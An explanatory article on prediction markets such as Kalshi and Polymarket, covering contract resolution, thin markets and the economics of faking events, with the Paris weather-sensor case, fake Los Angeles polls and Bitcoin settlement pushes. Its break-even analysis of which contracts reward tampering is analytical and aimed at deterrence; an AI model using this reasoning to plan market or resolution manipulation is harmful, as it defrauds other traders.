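# Prediction markets and the financial incentives to fake or expose events

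## What are prediction markets, and how do bets on events get paid?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on whether a stated event happens. The usual product, an event contract, pays a fixed sum, normally $1, if the official ruling (the "resolution") is that the stated outcome occurred, and nothing otherwise. Until the resolution, traders buy and sell the contract, typically at prices from 1 to 99 cents (Levy, 2026, *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*).

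Prediction markets predate the current boom. In 2003 the site Tradesports.com listed a security that would pay $100 if the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lost the post by the end of August, an example cited in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025). Today people trade on events such as basketball games, elections, the weather in a particular city and the words a politician will use in a speech. Some traders are hedging. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) describes a Houston fund that did this with a contract tied to California's auction of carbon allowances. Others trade because they think the current price is wrong. Many people read the prices without trading, and in January 2026 Dow Jones announced that it would show odds from one exchange, Polymarket, in *The Wall Street Journal* and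 its other publications.

### One contract from listing to payout

Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. For 2026 it listed the question "US strikes Iran by...?" with 63 deadlines between January 11 and December 31, each a separate contract. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reconstructs how these contracts traded. The March 31 contract shows the whole cycle.

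According to Saguillo and colleagues, a Polymarket contract starts when a user proposes a title, names a resolution source (the map, data feed, document or news report that will decide the outcome) and offers evidence that people want to trade the question. Polymarket then decides whether to list it. The listing includes a written rule defining what counts as the event.

Trading then pairs people who disagree. If one person bids 63 cents for a Yes share and another bids 37 cents for a No share, the system takes the combined $1, creates one share of each kind and gives each buyer the share they wanted. The dollar stays locked up until resolution, though either holder can sell their share earlier at the current price. Polymarket takes neither side of the bet, which is the main difference from a bookmaker.

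On February 21, 2026, the March 31 contract traded at 63 cents, which people read as a 63% chance of a strike by the end of March. If a trader gives the event a probability p, buying Yes at 63 cents has an expected profit of p − 0.63 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.63. Buying No at 37 cents has an expected profit of (1 − p) − 0.37, or 0.63 − p, which is positive when p is below 0.63. Traders on each side keep buying until the money behind the two views balances, so the price is a rough average of what traders believe, weighted by how much they will stake.

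Fan and colleagues note that reading a price as a probability assumes traders are indifferent to risk and value a dollar at payout as much as a dollar today. Fees and traders' habits also make prices slightly less accurate as probabilities. The Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some institutions make their money from small traders who overprice longshots. Kalshi, the largest US exchange, says it found in its own research that events priced at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time. The price displayed on Polymarket may not be one at which anyone can trade. According to its *How Are Prices Calculated*, the site shows the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, unless the two are more than 10 cents apart, in which case it shows the price of the last trade.

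The price also applies only to the question in the contract. On February 21, the contract for a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents and the one for December 31 cost 75 cents, so traders thought a strike was unlikely within the week but likely by the end of the year.

The United States struck Iran on February 28, so Yes was the right answer for every deadline from that day on, including March 31. The person, company, vote or program that reports the outcome to the market is called the oracle. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome, which stands unless someone disputes it, and holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputes. Winning shares then redeem for $1 each and losing shares become worthless, as Polymarket's *Resolution* explains. Someone who had bought a Yes share at 63 cents a week before the strike made 37 cents, a return of about 59%, and the person on the other side lost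 37 cents.

### The rules and the source decide who gets paid

In the Iran case the ruling matched the event, but this doesn't always happen. According to Polymarket's *How Are Markets Clarified*, the title describes a market but the rules define how it resolves, and in rare cases the company adds "additional context" to the rules after trading has begun. Two people can therefore agree about what happened and still disagree about which share should pay out.

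Saguillo and colleagues describe a chess market that could accept only one outcome as true, although the 2024 World Blitz Championship ended with both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi as winners. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trading. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed Yes, another participant challenged the proposal, and the final ruling was still Yes. Holders of Yes collected a dollar a share, and holders of No got nothing. Liu and colleagues treat such an error as a security failure as well as a mistake of fact because it moves money from one group of traders to another.

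Kalshi decides outcomes itself. Each contract's terms name the source, and once the contract expires, the company applies those terms to what the source has published, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Most markets settle within a few hours, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, but settlement takes longer when the source agency, such as a sports league or a government office, delays or revises its data. Trading can continue in the meantime. Some contracts do not pay all or nothing. If an athlete never takes the field, for instance, the rules may call for paying the last fair price, such as 70 cents.

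Brokers that sell these contracts to the public have no say in how the contracts are settled. Robinhood's *How event contracts work* warns customers that the exchange's determination is final and that Robinhood cannot override it, even if a sports app or news site reports a different result.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees derivatives. Two businesses use the name Polymarket. The name usually refers to the offshore crypto platform, which the CFTC does not regulate and which Americans can reach with a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. The other is QCX LLC, a separate exchange registered with the CFTC, according to Polymarket US's *Market Integrity*. In April 2026, the offshore platform had $9 billion in trading and QCX had $1.3 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading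 volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*.

Trading volume has grown rapidly since then. Pew Research Center put combined monthly volume on Kalshi and the offshore Polymarket at less than $5 billion in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) cites a count by the venture investor a16z crypto of $123.6 billion for the whole industry in October 2026, a record. Kalshi accounts for most of the industry's volume. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts Kalshi's third-quarter volume at about $142 billion. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) gives October figures of $98 billion and $15 billion for the two companies. The larger figure must be Kalshi's, since the offshore Polymarket took almost four years, up to September 2026, to reach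 a total of about $110 billion.

These sums are a poor measure of how much cash people have at risk. The standard measure counts every contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid, so a thousand contracts bought at one cent each add $1,000 to the volume but cost $10. The distortion is greatest for parlays, which Kalshi calls combos and which pay in full only if several events all go the bettor's way. On a record Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi's volume reached $3.01 billion. Long-shot parlays made up 38% of that, but bettors had staked just $4.1 million on them, or roughly a third of a cent per dollar of volume, according to *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026). Open interest, which tracks the money in contracts that are still live, is a more conservative measure. It stood at $1.48 billion across the industry in the week ending June 15, 2026, according to *Charts*, a data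 series from a16z crypto (Holloway and Hackett). Trading volumes are also not directly comparable with the $14 billion or so that Americans wagered each month at legal sportsbooks in 2025, because that figure counts stakes.

Most of the betting is on sports. Chernikova reports that sports contracts and combos made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Politics has a larger share on the offshore platform, where it accounted for 32% of volume from July 2024 to the spring of 2026, compared with 4% on Kalshi. The 2026 midterm elections drew $2.7 billion on the two platforms, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*).

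### Most markets are thin

Most prediction markets see little trading, despite the large headline volumes. The offshore Polymarket's $110 billion in volume, measured at face value, covers 2.37 million markets, or about $46,000 each on average. The typical market trades less than that because a few popular questions draw so much of the money.

Market depth is how many contracts a person can buy or sell before the price shifts noticeably, so it matters to anyone trying to move a price. Suppose sellers are offering 100 Yes contracts at 40 cents, 50 more at 43 cents and 200 at 46 cents. A buyer with $100 spends $40 on the first lot, $21.50 on the second and the rest on contracts at 46 cents. The cheapest Yes on offer now costs 46 cents, even though nothing about the event has changed. If sellers had been offering 50,000 contracts at 40 cents, the same $100 would not have moved the price.

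Most markets on the congressional races that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, examined in August 2026 were shallow. Its *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 87% of these markets on Polymarket had drawn less than $10,000. In 69% of those small markets with current order books, $100 would move the price by 5 cents or more. Four markets in five had 100 or fewer wallets (crypto accounts), and the top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume. One trader can open several wallets, so the real concentration may be higher.

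The count dates from before betting increased in the autumn. Anti-Corruption Data Collective had found $133 million in bets on the congressional races by August 10, whereas Radde gives almost $1.9 billion by November 4. This money was probably not spread evenly, since in August the top 50 races already held 95% of Kalshi's congressional volume and 75% of Polymarket's.

### Where false evidence can act

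People have a reason to invent evidence when $100 can move a price and a single web page can decide a payout. A synthetic event is an event, or a record of one, that someone fabricated or staged so that others would believe it or count it. Examples include made-up polls, altered maps, doctored sensor readings, stunts staged for the cameras and AI-generated videos. Most documented cases involve false polls, altered records and pressure on reporters, while AI-made media have played a small part so far.

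A hypothetical contract shows the three places where such evidence can have an effect. The question is "Will the Harrow Bridge close before June 1?", and the contract resolves Yes if the city's road-status page lists the bridge as closed at any time before that date. A Yes share costs 20 cents.

Price manipulation means moving a contract's price with false news or with trades made for that purpose. Suppose a trader buys Yes at 20 cents and then posts a forged engineer's memo about cracks in the bridge deck. Other traders believe it and bid the price up to 35 cents, and the forger sells. The bridge stays open and the contract correctly resolves No, but the forger has made 15 cents a share at the expense of whoever bought at 35 cents. In a thin market, a large purchase alone might raise the price. Some manipulators may not care about profit. Levy records the worry that wealthy partisans could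 bid up a candidate's odds and accept the loss so that the candidate could raise funds as the apparent front-runner. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, answers that the price will snap back and the manipulator will lose money. However, he was speaking of highly liquid markets with strong traders, and most of the markets in the August count were not like that.

Resolution manipulation means getting a false outcome ruled true, by altering the source or influencing the oracle. Here the trader pays a clerk to mark the bridge as closed on the status page for ten minutes one night, while cars keep driving across it. The rule refers only to the page, so Yes pays $1. Nobody else has to believe the lie, and the trader does not have to find a buyer before the lie is exposed. Liu and colleagues point out that once the true answer is plain, shares in the losing side can trade near zero, and a corrupt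 ruling would redeem them at full value.

Outcome manipulation means causing or preventing the event itself in order to win a bet. The trader phones the city with a false report that a barge has struck one of the piers, and engineers close the bridge for two hours to inspect it. The status page correctly lists the bridge as closed, so the contract pays $1 under its rules. Checking the status page would reveal no error, because only the reason for the closure was false. The trader could also have closed the bridge without lying, by parking a truck across both lanes. If the forged memo about cracks had frightened the city into closing the bridge, its author would have manipulated the outcome by accident.

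## When does faking an event pay?

In the Harrow Bridge example, the faker who bribed the clerk kept the contracts until the oracle ruled, while the one who forged the engineer's memo sold while other traders still believed it. A short calculation for each shows why the profit on a $119 bet can cover the cost of a fraud when the profit on a $6,300 bet may not.

### Holding to payout

Suppose a trader buys q contracts at an average price of p dollars and then fakes the evidence. Let π be the chance that the oracle rules the false outcome true, in which case each contract pays $1. The contracts cost qp dollars and pay qπ on average, so the bet earns q(π − p) on average. The trader also pays C to make the fake and has a chance d of being caught and paying a penalty F.

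expected profit = q(π − p) − C − dF

In the bridge example, suppose the trader buys 1,000 Yes contracts at 20 cents and pays the clerk $300. There is a 90% chance that the ruling favors the trader and a 5% chance of a $5,000 penalty. On average, the bet earns 1,000 × (0.90 − 0.20) = $700. Subtracting $300 for the clerk and $250 for the expected penalty leaves an expected profit of $150.

Setting the profit to zero and solving for π gives the break-even chance, the lowest chance of success at which the fraud is worth trying:

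π* = p + (C + dF)/q

At 20 cents a contract, with $550 in other costs spread over 1,000 contracts, the trader breaks even only if the clerk delivers at least 75% of the time. If the trader bought 10,000 contracts at the same price, the other costs would fall to 5.5 cents a contract and the break-even chance to about 26%.

According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a Polymarket trader staked $119 in April 2026 on one day's high temperature in Paris and made $21,398 after the reading jumped at an airport sensor. French police investigated the jump for tampering. The trader must have held about 21,500 contracts, at a little over half a cent each. With no other costs, the break-even chance of success is about 0.6%, or one success in 180 tries. If travel and equipment cost $100 and there was a 3% chance of a $30,000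 penalty, C + dF would be $1,000 and the break-even chance would rise to 0.0055 + 1,000/21,500, or about 5%.

DL News reports two other winning bets on Paris temperatures that month, both at shorter odds. One bettor won nearly $14,000 on a $735 bet, and another turned $500 into more than $3,000. The winnings alone do not show that any of these bettors tampered with the sensor, but they show how much the payoff depends on the odds.

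| Stake and result | Price per contract | Break-even chance, no other costs | Break-even chance, $1,000 of other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119, profit of $21,398 | 0.6 cents | 0.6% | 5% |
| $735, winnings of nearly $14,000 | 5 cents | 5% | 12% |
| $500, return of just over $3,000 | 17 cents | 17% | 50% |

A trader with a fixed stake W can buy W/p contracts, so the break-even chance is p × (1 + (C + dF)/W), which is proportional to the price. With a $119 stake and $1,000 of other costs, the multiplier is 9.4. At any price above about 10.6 cents, the break-even chance is therefore over 100%, and the fraud loses money even if it is certain to work.

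If a fake were sure to succeed, C + dF would have to exceed $21,398 to offset a win like the one in Paris. With a $30,000 penalty and a negligible C, the faker would have to be caught about 71% of the time. A fixed penalty also deters less as bets grow, because the gain rises with q and F does not. Liu and colleagues apply this logic to the people who vote on disputed outcomes. Their settlement design requires that the money needed to control a vote, which voters can lose if they vote wrongly, be at least as large as the possible gain from a false ruling.

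Estimating F also requires putting a dollar value on things like a prison sentence or a lost job, and nobody outside the fraud knows d. The formula is better for comparing contracts than for predicting what a particular person will do.

### Buying enough contracts

Traders often can't buy all the long-shot contracts they want at the stated price, though the examples so far assume they can. Someone who sells a Yes contract at 5 cents has to lock up 95 cents until the resolution to earn 5, so few people offer many of them. Li, Chaliasos and Xu (2026), in *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets*, examined Polymarket's order books for such contracts. Outside the most liquid quarter of markets, buying 10,000 shares cost 6.6 times the midpoint price. In 93% of active markets with one side under 5 cents, nobody could buy 100,000 shares of that side for less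 than twice the midpoint.

The average price per share, p, rises with the number of shares bought, q. If a contract shows a midpoint of 2 cents, 10,000 shares at 6.6 times that price cost $1,320 instead of $200, and the break-even chance of success rises from 2% to 13% before any other costs. That would not stop a faker who expects to succeed half the time, but it limits how much the faker can win, so thin markets protect against large frauds better than small ones.

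### Selling before the correction

A trader who sells early does not need a false ruling. If s is the average sale price, then:

expected profit = q(s − p) − C − dF

The break-even sale price is p + (C + dF)/q, the same expression as for the break-even probability. A trader who already holds the contracts should expect to make more by selling if the sale price s is above π, and by holding if it is below. For example, a false poll can raise the price of a candidate's contract but has little effect on the votes that decide it, so whoever faked the poll would have to sell before other traders learned it was false.

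In August 2026 a fabricated poll put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass well ahead of her rival. Within 15 minutes of its release, the price of a Bass contract on Kalshi rose from about 63 cents to about 65 (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, 2026). The man behind the poll said that nobody involved had bet on the race (Michigan Public, *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, 2026). A hypothetical trader who bought 10,000 contracts at 63 cents, for $6,300, and sold them all at 65 cents would have made a gross profit of $200.

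Fees could take all of this profit. Both exchanges charge traders who accept an existing offer ("takers") a rate times the number of contracts times p(1 − p). Polymarket's rate for elections is 0.05, so the fees would be $117 on the purchase and $114 on the sale, for a loss of about $30. Kalshi's rate is 0.07, so the fees would total $322, for a loss of about $122. Traders who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it ("makers") pay nothing on Polymarket and a quarter of the taker fee on Kalshi, according to the trade site InGame (2026). A forger knows when the fake will be published, so they could buy as a maker beforehand and post offers to sell at 65 cents. If other traders accepted all the offers, the profit before C and dF would be $200 on Polymarket and about $120 on Kalshi. A 1% chance of a $20,000 penalty would wipe out either profit.

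The order would also have been hard to fill. Peoples and colleagues note that a typical trade on the race was under $10 in the days before Bass shared the poll. A $6,300 purchase would probably have pushed the price up before the poll appeared, and the sale would have pushed it back down.

The American Prospect found that the Polymarket contract rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70 cents four days after its release. Buying 10,000 contracts at 61 cents and selling them at the peak would have earned $900 before taker fees and about $676 after them. But nobody knows the peak in advance, and the poll may not have caused the whole rise.

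The gap between buying and selling prices matters much more to a trader who sells early than to one who holds to payout, because the holder pays it only when buying. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured this gap on 600 Polymarket markets. The distance from the midpoint to the nearest offer was about 4% of the midpoint for contracts trading near 50 cents, and 13% to 18% for those under 10 cents. If the midpoint is 5 cents and the distance is 15%, a buyer pays 5.75 cents. Holding to payout then breaks even if the contract has a 5.75% chance of paying out, while selling early breaks even only if the midpoint rises by about 30%.

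### Contracts that reward faking

Long odds help a faker only if the fake can work, because the profit depends on the gap between π and p. A contract on an alien landing may cost half a cent, but it is a poor target if no fake would persuade the oracle.

π is highest when a single source decides the outcome, since one successful fake is then enough. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the Paris area had recorded the jump, but the contract did not refer to any other station. Polymarket later switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. That moved the target without adding a second reading.

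When a contract pays out at a sharp threshold, a small falsehood can earn the full payout. Suppose one contract pays $1 if the high temperature reaches 20 degrees and another pays 5 cents per degree. If the true high is 19.5, overstating it by one degree earns an extra $1 on the first contract and 5 cents on the second.

Trading in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts shows how people respond to thresholds. These contracts pay $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start, so a holder can buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price over the line. The trades are real, so this is outcome manipulation, but the same profit formula applies, with C as the cost of the push. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after Polymarket launched the contract, net orders in the final ten seconds on Binance,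 the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the two sides were almost evenly priced, because a small push is most likely to change the result there.

Long shots paid off too. A side that traders gave a chance of 90% or more just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when unusually heavy late orders ran against it. Someone who held the other side at 10 cents or less therefore gained at least 24 cents a contract on average, before paying for the late orders. Some of those orders may have been honest reactions to news, but the price partly reversed within ten seconds, which is more typical of an attempt to move the price than of news.

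A near deadline leaves little time to correct a false record, and it can also create the long odds. On the day of the $119 bet, the temperature in Paris had peaked in the late afternoon and begun to fall before the jump, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). That probably explains why other traders would sell for half a cent. In the Bitcoin data, the late surge in orders was 50% for Polymarket's five-minute contract and about 7% for its fifteen-minute contract, which settled by the same rule. Over a longer window, ordinary trading moves the price further from the line, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the outcome.

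Faking an event is less likely to pay if the exchange can take the money back. Let r be the chance that it reverses a false payout. The holder then collects with probability π(1 − r), and the break-even chance rises from π* to π*/(1 − r). If the exchange reversed half of all false payouts, the Paris example with $1,000 of other costs would need a success rate of about 10% instead of 5%. Where a vote of token holders is final, r is close to zero because, as Liu and colleagues point out, there is no independent check on a corrupt vote.

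### Changing one rule

Suppose Polymarket had required matching readings from three independent weather stations in Paris. The $119 stake and the 21,500 contracts stay the same, and each station still costs $100 to fake and carries a 3% risk of a $30,000 penalty. If the faker has an 80% chance of success at each station, the chance of succeeding at all three is π = 0.8³, or 51%. The cost of the fakes triples, and the chance of getting caught rises to about 9%.

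A different rule would use the middle of the three readings. The faker would then have to falsify only two of them.

| Chance of faking one station | Expected profit, one station | Expected profit, middle of three | Expected profit, all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $16,100 | $11,700 | $8,000 |
| 30% | $5,300 | −$200 | −$2,500 |

Extra readings make the fraud unprofitable if each station is hard to tamper with. They reduce the profit even when tampering is easy, but the fraud still pays well because the contracts were so cheap. Adding more sensors therefore works best when combined with better fences around them.

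If a Yes requires every station to agree, a trader who holds No can block a true Yes by spoiling one station's reading. If the market instead settles on the middle of three readings, either side has to falsify two. Neither rule helps unless the readings are independent, and three websites that republish one sensor's data count as one source.

Polymarket made a comparable change to its Bitcoin contracts in August 2026, when it began to settle them on an average price. From August 14, that average covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far, so a trader must spend more to get the same effect. Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets as likely manipulators in the 79 days before the change. Those wallets made $7.4 million in the windows with suspicious late orders during that period, and $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

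Part of that drop could have happened without the rule, because Dai and colleagues picked wallets that had made money, and some of them had probably just been lucky. Better evidence that the rule worked is that the surge in late orders also largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes against the favored side won no more often than in normal windows.

### What cheaper fakes change

AI tools that generate text, images and video lower C and may make a fake more convincing. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes an "AI-enabled flood" of fabricated content and uses the false polls as its leading example. The Republican pollster Chris Wilson told Peoples and colleagues that it has "never been easier to make invented numbers look legitimate".

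A lower C matters more when the bet is small. In the Paris example, cutting C from $100 to zero lowers the break-even chance by less than half a percentage point, because the saving is spread over 21,500 contracts and the expected penalty is nine times as large. For the $200 trade on the Los Angeles race, a fake that costs $500 to make can never pay, while one that costs $5 leaves $195 before fees and penalties. Since most markets are thin and offer only small profits, cheap fabrication probably adds more small frauds than large ones.

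The quality of a fake matters when a person has to believe it. Two poll trackers, *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne, left the false polls out of their databases because the pollster had not supplied basic information and did not answer their questions. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that the firm might have invented plausible answers. A language model can write a methodology statement and polite replies to follow-up questions in seconds, which could raise s and give the forger more time to sell.

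But AI does not add buyers to a thin market or reduce the penalty, and a generated video cannot change a thermometer reading or an entry in a city's database. AI hardly changes π for a contract that settles on a physical sensor, but it changes π more where the oracle relies on news reports or material posted online. Cheap fakes can also raise s only to a limited extent. If they become common, traders will give less weight to any unsigned memo or unknown pollster, and those who recognize a fake can make money by betting against it.

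### Partisans who accept a loss

The formula also covers partisans who bid up a candidate's odds at a loss, with an added term, B, for the dollar value of what they gain elsewhere, such as donations, press coverage or votes. A partisan who holds to payout comes out ahead when q(π − p) + B is greater than C + dF, even if q(π − p) is negative.

Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning and a supporter buys 10,000 contracts at an average of 40 cents to make the race look close. The expected trading loss is 10,000 × (0.40 − 0.30) = $1,000. If the higher price brings in $5,000 of donations, the campaign gains $4,000 more than the supporter expects to lose. In the small congressional markets where $100 was enough to move the price by 5 cents or more, the supporter could lose at most $100, although the price might not stay up for long.

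How long an inflated price stays up depends partly on the other traders. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a large, biased trader among others who partly follow the market price. If the others treat the higher price as information, their own purchases hold it up and the biased trader needs to buy less. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) implies that markets are harder to move when they have more traders and when those traders learn less from the price.

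Taking back the winnings from a false ruling does little to deter a partisan who never expected to win the bet. A market deep enough to make moving the price expensive would deter one, as would a credible penalty. A partisan can also spread a false poll without buying any contracts. The payoff is then B − C − dF, and cheaper fabrication raises it in the same way whether or not a prediction market exists.

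## Can false news move the odds, and for how long?

In August 2026, a website called Median Strategies published fake polls of races in Wisconsin, Nevada and California without interviewing any voters. Traders seem to have responded to only one of the three, which raised the price of Karen Bass's contract by 2 cents.

### The Median Strategies polls

In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Median gave Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, a 23-point lead over David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive. Axios notes that this matched the general expectation that Hong would win. Crowley won by about 4,000 votes, 39.8% to 39.3%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report showing large lead* (2026). Median's creator kept up the pretense by announcing that the firm had got Wisconsin wrong, according to The Daily Beast's *Polling Firm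 Reveals Bonkers Reason for Shutdown* (2026). In Nevada, Median put the Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, five points ahead in his race for reelection.

The Los Angeles poll came out on Thursday, August 13. It put Bass almost 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a city council member, in the runoff due on November 3. Median said it had surveyed 560 voters between July 30 and August 5, with a margin of error of 4.1 points, according to *Mysterious Polling Firm Closes After Releasing Fake Poll Results in L.A.* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. That margin is consistent with the sample size under the usual formula, 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of people surveyed.

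Median reported that 85.23% of those who had voted in the primary for Spencer Pratt, a reality TV star endorsed by President Trump, would now back Bass. That figure should have looked odd. If a quarter of the 560 had voted for Pratt, the same formula gives a margin of error of about 8 points for that group, so the two decimal places were false precision.

The fake poll was a three-page document with one sentence on method, and Median had 21 followers on X, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'* (2026). Bass's campaign shared it anyway. The *California Post* and several local television and radio stations covered it, according to LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026). Pratt then posted the *California Post* article to ridicule the idea that his voters would turn to Bass, and his post had 38,000 likes by the following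 Monday.

Alex Stack, a campaign spokesman, said campaign leaders had reviewed the polling memo and trusted it because several news outlets had reported on it. But the outlets cannot have checked much, since no interviews had been done. Michael Traugott, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, blames the habit of covering campaigns as horse races, which favors the newest numbers, and adds that local outlets rarely have a polling expert. Traugott's *Reading the 2026 Polls* (2026) misnames the firm "Meridian Strategies", so readers may see the case under either name.

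Noah Goldberg, a reporter at the *Los Angeles Times*, kept asking Median questions, and on Monday, August 17, the firm admitted that the polls were fake. Its website called them a "short-term social experiment". Three days later *The Guardian* published an interview with Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate whom it had traced through the site's domain registration and a GitHub profile. According to Mediaite's summary, *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* (2026), Prakash said he had wanted to see whether fake polls could get into circulation. He had worked alone and used AI to build the website. AI helped Median look like a polling firm, but traders reacted to a few false percentages that anyone could have typed.

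### What the prices did

Bass's contract had already moved much further over the summer. In early June, while primary votes were still coming in and Pratt looked like her probable opponent, traders on both exchanges priced a Bass win in November at about 75 cents, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See Bass-Pratt Runoff Taking Shape For Los Angeles Mayor* (2026). By mid-August, with Raman in the runoff instead, the price had fallen to the low 60s.

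Peoples and colleagues, in the Associated Press, looked at the first few minutes afterward. Dayen, in *The American Prospect*, followed the price until the hoax came out.

| Account | Exchange | Before | Soon after | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples and colleagues | Kalshi | about 63 cents | about 65 cents, within 15 minutes | not given |
| Dayen | Kalshi | 64.3 cents | 65.9 cents | 67.2 cents |
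| Dayen | Polymarket | 61 cents, the day before | not given | 70 cents, early on August 17 |

The Kalshi figures are closer than they look. Peoples and colleagues time the rise from Median's own post, while Dayen refers to the *California Post* story, which appeared at 10:53 p.m. Eastern time. They may also have read the price differently, since a midpoint and a last trade can easily differ by a cent. Either way, the early rise was between 1.6 and 2 cents.

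The reports differ more on the buying. Peoples and colleagues found that roughly 20 accounts on Polymarket bought thousands of contracts on Bass six minutes after the campaign's post. Dayen restates this as 20 trades within 15 minutes, and LAist as thousands of trades. The difference between contracts and trades matters because a few people could together have bought 3,000 contracts, for example, at 62 cents each for about $1,900, whereas 3,000 separate trades would have been a huge surge in a market where the typical trade was under $10.

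The poll probably caused the first 2 cents of the rise on Kalshi, because the price rose within minutes and neither account mentions other news about the race that evening. The climb to 70 cents on Polymarket took more than three days and is much harder to attribute to the poll. Polymarket started about 3 cents below Kalshi, so some of the climb may have closed that gap. Dayen also noticed a single $6,000 bet on Bass around the time of the poll, which could have lifted the price by itself.

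Traders normally close a gap between two exchanges by buying on the cheaper one and selling on the more expensive one. If the two peaks had coincided, a trader could have bought Yes on Kalshi at 67.2 cents and No on Polymarket at 30 cents, and collected $1 whoever won. The gross profit is 2.8 cents, but taker fees come to about 2.6 cents and the money is locked up until November. So almost nobody had a reason to close the gap, and Polymarket's 9-cent climb may contain little more information than Kalshi's 3-cent climb.

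Peoples and colleagues saw no discernible movement on either exchange when the Wisconsin and Nevada polls came out. These two polls are the nearest thing to a comparison group for the Bass poll, since the same person invented all three. The difference may be that no candidate of Bass's prominence shared the other polls, or that the Wisconsin poll matched what traders already believed, whereas a 12-point lead for Bass was a surprise after a bad summer. Three polls are too few to tell which explanation is right. Kalshi's spokesman offered another, that election markets filter out misinformation, but prices can also stay the same because traders haven't noticed a fake poll.

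Dayen reports that the price on Kalshi fell after the confession, but not by how much. The fall is further evidence that some traders had believed the poll, although the news also embarrassed Bass's campaign, which alone could have lowered the price. If the price returned to 64 cents, the poll had added up to 3 cents to it.

The false price therefore lasted about four days, and it seems to have ended when a reporter exposed the poll. A trader who knew the poll was fake could have profited by betting against Bass at 67 cents, but apparently too few people knew, or too few cared to bet.

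### Who was buying

A false poll can bring a campaign donations and attention, so Dayen went too far when he argued, two days after the confession, that nobody would circulate fake polls except to game a prediction market. Later reporting also counts against his claim. Kalshi examined Prakash's account and found no bets on the races in the polls, according to two people whom Michigan Public cites as having direct knowledge of the trades. A Polymarket employee said that Prakash did not appear to have an account there, but this is weaker evidence because the offshore platform lets people trade anonymously with cryptocurrency.

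Both findings are only about Prakash. The 20 or so Polymarket accounts that bought after the campaign's post may have belonged to ordinary traders reacting to the news, or to one trader with many wallets. Dayen looked for a large purchase followed by a sell-off but found no clear sign of one.

The scheme Dayen suspected works like the forged memo in the Harrow Bridge example. In the stock market, people call it a "pump and dump", and promoters use spam emails, internet forums and fake press releases to carry it out. It works best with penny stocks, the shares of tiny companies, because few people trade them and information about them is scarce. Many election contracts share both features. But a penny stock can rise tenfold, while a contract that costs 63 cents can never be worth more than $1, so pumping a front-runner like Bass leaves little room for profit.

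### Random trades in 817 markets

Prices move for many reasons, so we can't tell from one hoax what the price would have done without it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, reports an experiment that dealt with this problem by pushing prices at random and comparing the results. They ran it on Manifold, where users bet a currency called Mana that they could, at the time, convert into charity donations at 100 Mana to the dollar.

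Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in one group until the Yes price rose 5 points, bought No in another until it fell 5 points, and left the third alone. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the groups came from the trades.

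| Time since the trade | Gap between the Yes and No groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders corrected the odds slowly, and more than half of the effect remained after two months. Most of the early correction came in the first week.

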